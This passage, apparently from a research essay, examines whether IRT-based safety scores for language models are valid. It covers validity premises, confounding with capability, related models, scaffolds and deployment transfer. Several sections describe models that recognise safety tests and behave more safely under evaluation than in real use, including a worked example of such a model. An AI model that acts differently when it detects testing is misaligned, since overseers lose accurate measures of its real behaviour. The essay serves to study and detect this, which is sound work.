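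The 192 models in the largest safety calibration probably differ in whether they can recognise a test. Many are small or old, but the set also includes Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can tell when they are in an evaluation, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. Recalibrating on newer models would keep the item parameters up to date, but it would also raise the share of models that recognise the test.

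An evaluator can look for a shared reaction by giving each model the same requests with and without signs of a test, while keeping the item parameters fixed. This works like the before-and-after comparison for safety training, except that the two measurements differ in the signs of a test rather than in training. On the 40-item test in that example, a rise in θ from 0 to 1.69 would be about 3.7 times its standard error, so an effect as large as the one in the audit experiments would be easy to detect. The comparison detects only reactions to signs that the evaluator removed. If the second form still looks like a test to the model, both estimates of θ will be off by a similar amount, and the difference between them will be close to zero.

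## From an estimated trait to a claim about alignment

Suppose safety training raises a model's θ on unseen harmful requests, control runs show no such rise, and nothing in the responses looks odd. A developer might conclude that the model is now better aligned. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The items measure a real attribute of models.
2. Differences in this attribute cause the differences in responses.
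3. The attribute is the intended one and not general capability.
4. More of it is better.
5. It carries over from the test to deployment, meaning real use.

The conclusion requires all five to hold. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 59% likely, and if each is 80% likely, it is 33% likely.

The first two premises come from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) explains that validity under this definition depends on whether those conditions are true, not on the evidence for them. A test can therefore be valid before anyone has shown that it is, or invalid despite strong evidence in its favor.

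Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks whether the claims people base on a score are plausible. The analyst writes out each inference that leads from the responses to the claim, along with its assumptions, and checks them. The same θ can pass this check for one claim and fail it for another. Kane also separates interpreting a score from using it. θ might correctly describe how often a model refuses and still be a bad basis for release decisions, for example if using it led developers to build models that refuse harmless requests.

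### Whether there is an attribute to measure

Fitting the 2PL produces a θ for almost any response matrix, even one that mixes spelling questions with requests for malware. An estimate is therefore not evidence that a trait exists. Researchers first have to define the trait they want to measure. Truong and colleagues cite a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that about 22% did not define what they measure.

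Stewart and colleagues chose the tendency to refuse harmful requests as a candidate trait because it is narrower than "safety". They consider it a strong candidate because developers deliberately train models to refuse, and that training could have produced such a disposition. Even so, a single trait did not explain the HarmBench responses. A rise in θ on the whole benchmark therefore can't be read as a rise in one attribute, although a rise on direct requests alone might be.

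A more radical objection is that there may be no hidden trait. Truong and Koyejo describe three ways to understand a score. In classical test theory, it estimates the average result over many repetitions of the test. In IRT, it reflects a position on a hidden scale. In network models, the items influence each other directly, and the score only summarises the state of the network. The three often fit the same data equally well.

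For language models, the network view can't be literally true during a test, because each prompt starts a new conversation. But the links could form in training. Learning to refuse requests about fraud may make a model more likely to refuse requests about scams, but no more likely to refuse requests about weapons. Refusals would then be correlated even though no general tendency produced them. Training a model to refuse one kind of request and testing it on the others would help decide between these views. If a general tendency exists and the training strengthened it, refusals should rise on all the other kinds, not only those that resemble the training data.

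### Related models are not independent test-takers

Evidence for a common trait comes from correlations across models, but many of those models are related, for example because they share a developer. Suppose 20 models come from developer X and 20 from developer Y. Within each developer's models, scores on fraud and weapons are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. But X trains hard against both harms, so its models average +1 on both scores, while Y's average −1. Across all 40 models, the two scores correlate at 0.5. The first eigenvalue is then three times the second, which just reaches the cut-off that Zhang and colleagues set for treating safety as one trait. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two developers, so it is much weaker evidence for a common trait than the same correlation across 40 independent models would be.

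In 2026, Preston Botter, one of Stewart's co-authors, listed eight open problems in treating benchmarks as measuring instruments. Stewart and colleagues refer to three of them, and the first and third bear on their decision to reduce the judges' five-point ratings to pass or fail. A statistical model that kept all five levels would need several thresholds for each item. These would have to be estimated from only 81 AI models, many of them related, with few responses at some levels. The thresholds could be wrong even if the statistical model predicted responses well.

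The second problem is with comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues say it has not been shown that their small groups of related models from OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to estimate separate item parameters, choose anchors or calculate the uncertainty. They therefore used simpler tests, but acknowledge that those tests have the same problems.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, raise a related concern. Besides having few test-takers, AI benchmarks have far more items than human tests, and the models' abilities may form clusters. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues warn that 30 test-takers are too few to recover the item parameters well. They recommend a check that analysts can run on their own results:

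1. Fit the IRT model to the real responses.
2. Use the fitted parameters to simulate a new response matrix of the same size.
3. Fit the IRT model again, and compare the new parameters with the ones used in the simulation.

This check will be too optimistic if the simulated models are independent of each other and the real ones are not. To show the effect of similarities between related models, the simulation has to include them, for example by giving models from one developer similar quirks on the same items.

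### What causes the responses

Stewart and colleagues tested only whether a single attribute exists. The test ruled one out, so they did not need to test whether it causes the scores. When a trait does pass the first test, the causal question is still open.

Ye and colleagues treat traits as patterns in a model's responses, but a pattern cannot cause the responses that make it up. To meet Borsboom and colleagues' second condition, something in the model has to produce the pattern. A component of the model's internal activity that makes refusals more likely would be enough, even if it is not a feeling or a belief.

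One could also reply that a benchmark does not need a common cause. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that benchmark developers seem to treat their items as a representative sample of some larger set of tasks. This approach suits language models better than people, because models can answer thousands of items without tiring. If we draw 1,000 requests at random from a defined collection and a model refuses 980, we can estimate its refusal rate on the rest without knowing why it refuses.

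No set of items, however large, can be proved to represent everything that a word like "safety" covers. Sampling supports a claim about the collection that the items came from, but most people use "better alignment" to make a claim about new kinds of request. That claim needs some reason to think that the same cause will affect the model's responses to those requests.

Borsboom and colleagues accordingly want validation research to study how an attribute affects the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes. With language models, researchers can intervene on the suspected cause. Suppose they strengthen an internal component linked to refusal, and the model's θ rises by 1. Under the 2PL, the log-odds of refusing each item should rise by that item's discrimination. For two items that the model refused half the time, with discriminations of 0.5 and 2, the refusal rates should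 rise to 62% and 88%. If the rates rise in a different pattern, such as only on items with a certain wording, the component is probably not what θ measures.

Even a real cause might fail this test, because the discriminations describe differences between models in the calibration sample, and a change within one model need not follow the same pattern. For example, models may differ mainly in how they treat borderline requests, while a new round of training changes only how one model treats dangerous requests. A failure would still matter, because the claim that training improved a model is about a change within that model.

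### Safety or general capability

A third possibility is that the trait exists and causes the responses but is not the one the developer had in mind. Ai2's results gave clear examples, since scores on BBQ and WMDP depended mainly on reasoning. A correlation between θ and good behaviour in deployment could have the same explanation. Suppose these correlations hold across a group of models:

| Pair | Correlation |
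|---|---|
| Safety θ and safe behaviour in deployment | 0.5 |
| Safety θ and capability | 0.7 |
| Capability and safe behaviour in deployment | 0.6 |

Among models of equal capability, the correlation between θ and safe behaviour would be

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14.

Most of what θ seemed to predict would come from capability, which evaluators can already measure in other ways.

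*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) addresses a similar confusion in capability benchmarks. Factor models leave out the size of the language models, so their capability estimates can reflect size instead. Scaling laws include size but don't account for measurement error. The paper's model combines the two approaches and did better than either alone on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A safety study could likewise include size and ability scores in its analysis to test whether θ explains anything beyond them.

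But adjusting for capability can remove too much. Recognizing a harmful request takes capability, so part of capability's effect on safety is genuine. If a model stops refusing harmless questions because it has become better at distinguishing them from harmful ones, users are better off, but an analysis that holds capability fixed would not count this improvement. An evaluator should adjust for capability when the claim is about whether developers changed a model's tendency to help with harmful requests, but not when it is about how safely the model will behave.

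Comparing one model before and after safety training avoids much of this difficulty, because the model's size stays the same and ability tests can show whether its competence changed. The difficulty remains when ranking models from different developers, which may differ in both size and competence.

### Whether more is better

Truong and colleagues left safety out of their roadmap because the right response to a sensitive request depends on context and values. The best response to a question about the lethal dose of a medicine, for example, may differ for a nurse, a novelist and someone in distress, and people who know all the facts may still disagree. They think such judgements raise different questions of validity from measuring an ability and need separate treatment. They still use safety benchmarks to illustrate adaptive testing and changes in θ over time, which is consistent because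 IRT can estimate a model's position on a scale without showing which position is desirable.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, includes the value implications of a score and the social consequences of using it in validity itself. For refusals, the values affect which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, and model B refuses 85% and 5%. A has the higher θ on harmful requests. If a share h of all requests is harmful, and answering a harmful request is k times as bad as refusing a harmless one, A is the better choice only if

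0.10hk > 0.15(1 − h).

k has to exceed 13.5 if 10% of requests are harmful, and 148.5 if 1% are. Two companies could accept the same values of θ and reasonably choose different models, because they have different users or weigh the harms differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make a similar point about averages across benchmarks, where choosing the weights is also a judgement about what matters.

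Propensity researchers respond by separating measurement from judgement. Romero and colleagues propose describing a model by a profile of many propensities instead of by its alignment. A score of +2 on risk aversion then does not establish whether that level is good for a financial adviser or for a system that defends a computer network. Romero and colleagues also cite several sources that call for attention to propensities, including the European Union's AI Code of Practice.

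In Romero and colleagues' test battery, the option that counts as correct is the one that fits the objective stated in the item. This makes the value judgement easier to see but does not remove it, because someone still has to choose the objective. The method also works less well when people disagree about the objective, as they do about many political questions.

But the separation solves a problem with the causal premise. If alignment is a relation between what a model tends to do and what people want, it can't be the attribute that causes the responses. If people changed their minds about what they want from a model, its alignment would change even though its answers stayed the same.

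### From the test to real use

Most safety benchmarks score single replies to single prompts, but companies increasingly deploy models as agents that carry out long tasks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and manages its work. *Model or Scaffold?* reviews earlier studies in which changing the scaffold moved the same model's score on coding tasks by up to 30 percentage points. Models kept their rankings when the scaffold changed, even though their absolute scores shifted.

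An additive IRT model would produce this result:

log-odds of success = model's ability + scaffold's contribution − task's difficulty.

A new scaffold shifts every model by the same amount, so their order stays the same. That is enough for picking the best model, but not for ensuring a low rate of failure. A drop in the success rate from 80% to 50% divides the odds of success by four. If a scaffold had an equally large effect on safety, a model that behaved badly once in 1,000 chats would do so about four times in 1,000 as an agent, and might still rank first. These studies measured coding ability, so they don't show that the effect on safety is this large. But companies deploy a model together with its scaffold, and a θ estimated from chat prompts describes only the model.

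Evidence that measured tendencies carry over is limited. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found their slight gain in prediction on exam-style questions, and Sun and colleagues found their consistent order of boldness on simulated tasks. Hsu and Arnesen studied real use, where all six of their models behaved better than in the evaluations. These results suggest that differences between models may carry over better than absolute levels do. None of the three studies compares an estimated θ with failures in deployment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their short tests can reproduce a benchmark but do not show that it predicts safety in deployment, and that serious claims about safety require such evidence.

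A direct test would estimate θ for a group of models and count their failures in later use. It would need more models than it might seem. With 40 independent models and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.70. Now suppose that the models come from eight families of five, and that models in a family correlate at 0.8 both on θ and on failures in use. The effective number of models is then roughly

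40 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8 × 0.8) = 11.

The interval widens to between −0.13 and 0.84, so the same result would no longer rule out a correlation of zero. Adding models from new families would help much more than adding models from the same families.

A strong correlation between θ and safe use would not be enough to support the claim that raising θ makes a model safer. Developers who care about safety may train their models to refuse harmful requests and also monitor their agents closely, in which case θ would predict safe use without affecting it. To test the claim, researchers would need to train several versions of one model to different levels of θ, deploy them in the same way and compare their failures.

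### Two models with the same θ

Suppose models A and B both get a θ of 1.7 on a test made up of harmful requests. A refuses because of a stable disposition, and would do the same with real users. B has a θ of 0 in ordinary use, but it recognises the test and answers every item as if its θ were 1.7 higher. That shift is about the median effect of the instruction to be cautious in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' audits. On requests with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, both models refuse 67% of the time in the test. With real users, A still refuses 67% of the time, but B refuses 27% of the time.

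Which premise is false for B depends on how the attribute is defined. If it is the tendency to refuse under test, θ measures it correctly in both models, but the last premise is false because B's tendency does not carry over to ordinary use. If it is the tendency to refuse in ordinary use, the second premise is false because B's score comes largely from its reaction to the test. When a benchmark does not define its attribute, it is unclear which premise is false, so its developers and its users can each assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

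Safety training can make the two cases diverge further. Suppose it raises both models' θ from 1.7 to 2.2. The disposition to refuse may have grown stronger in case A, while in case B training may only have strengthened the reaction to tests, especially if the training examples looked like test items. A control group would not reveal the difference, because the safety data caused θ to rise in both cases.

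To tell models A and B apart, researchers could look for the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it and give the models the same items again. B's refusal rate should fall towards 27%, while A's should stay near 67% even if A also recognises the test. This works only if researchers can find that activity and suppress it without affecting anything else.

Requests from real use would be more direct evidence. On 20 requests of the same difficulty and discrimination, A would refuse about 13 and B about 5, a gap of nearly three standard errors. So a small sample could separate these two models if the evaluator can get real requests of known difficulty and the models have no sign of being tested. Both conditions are hard to meet for the most dangerous requests, because few real users make such requests and evaluators can't safely let the models answer.
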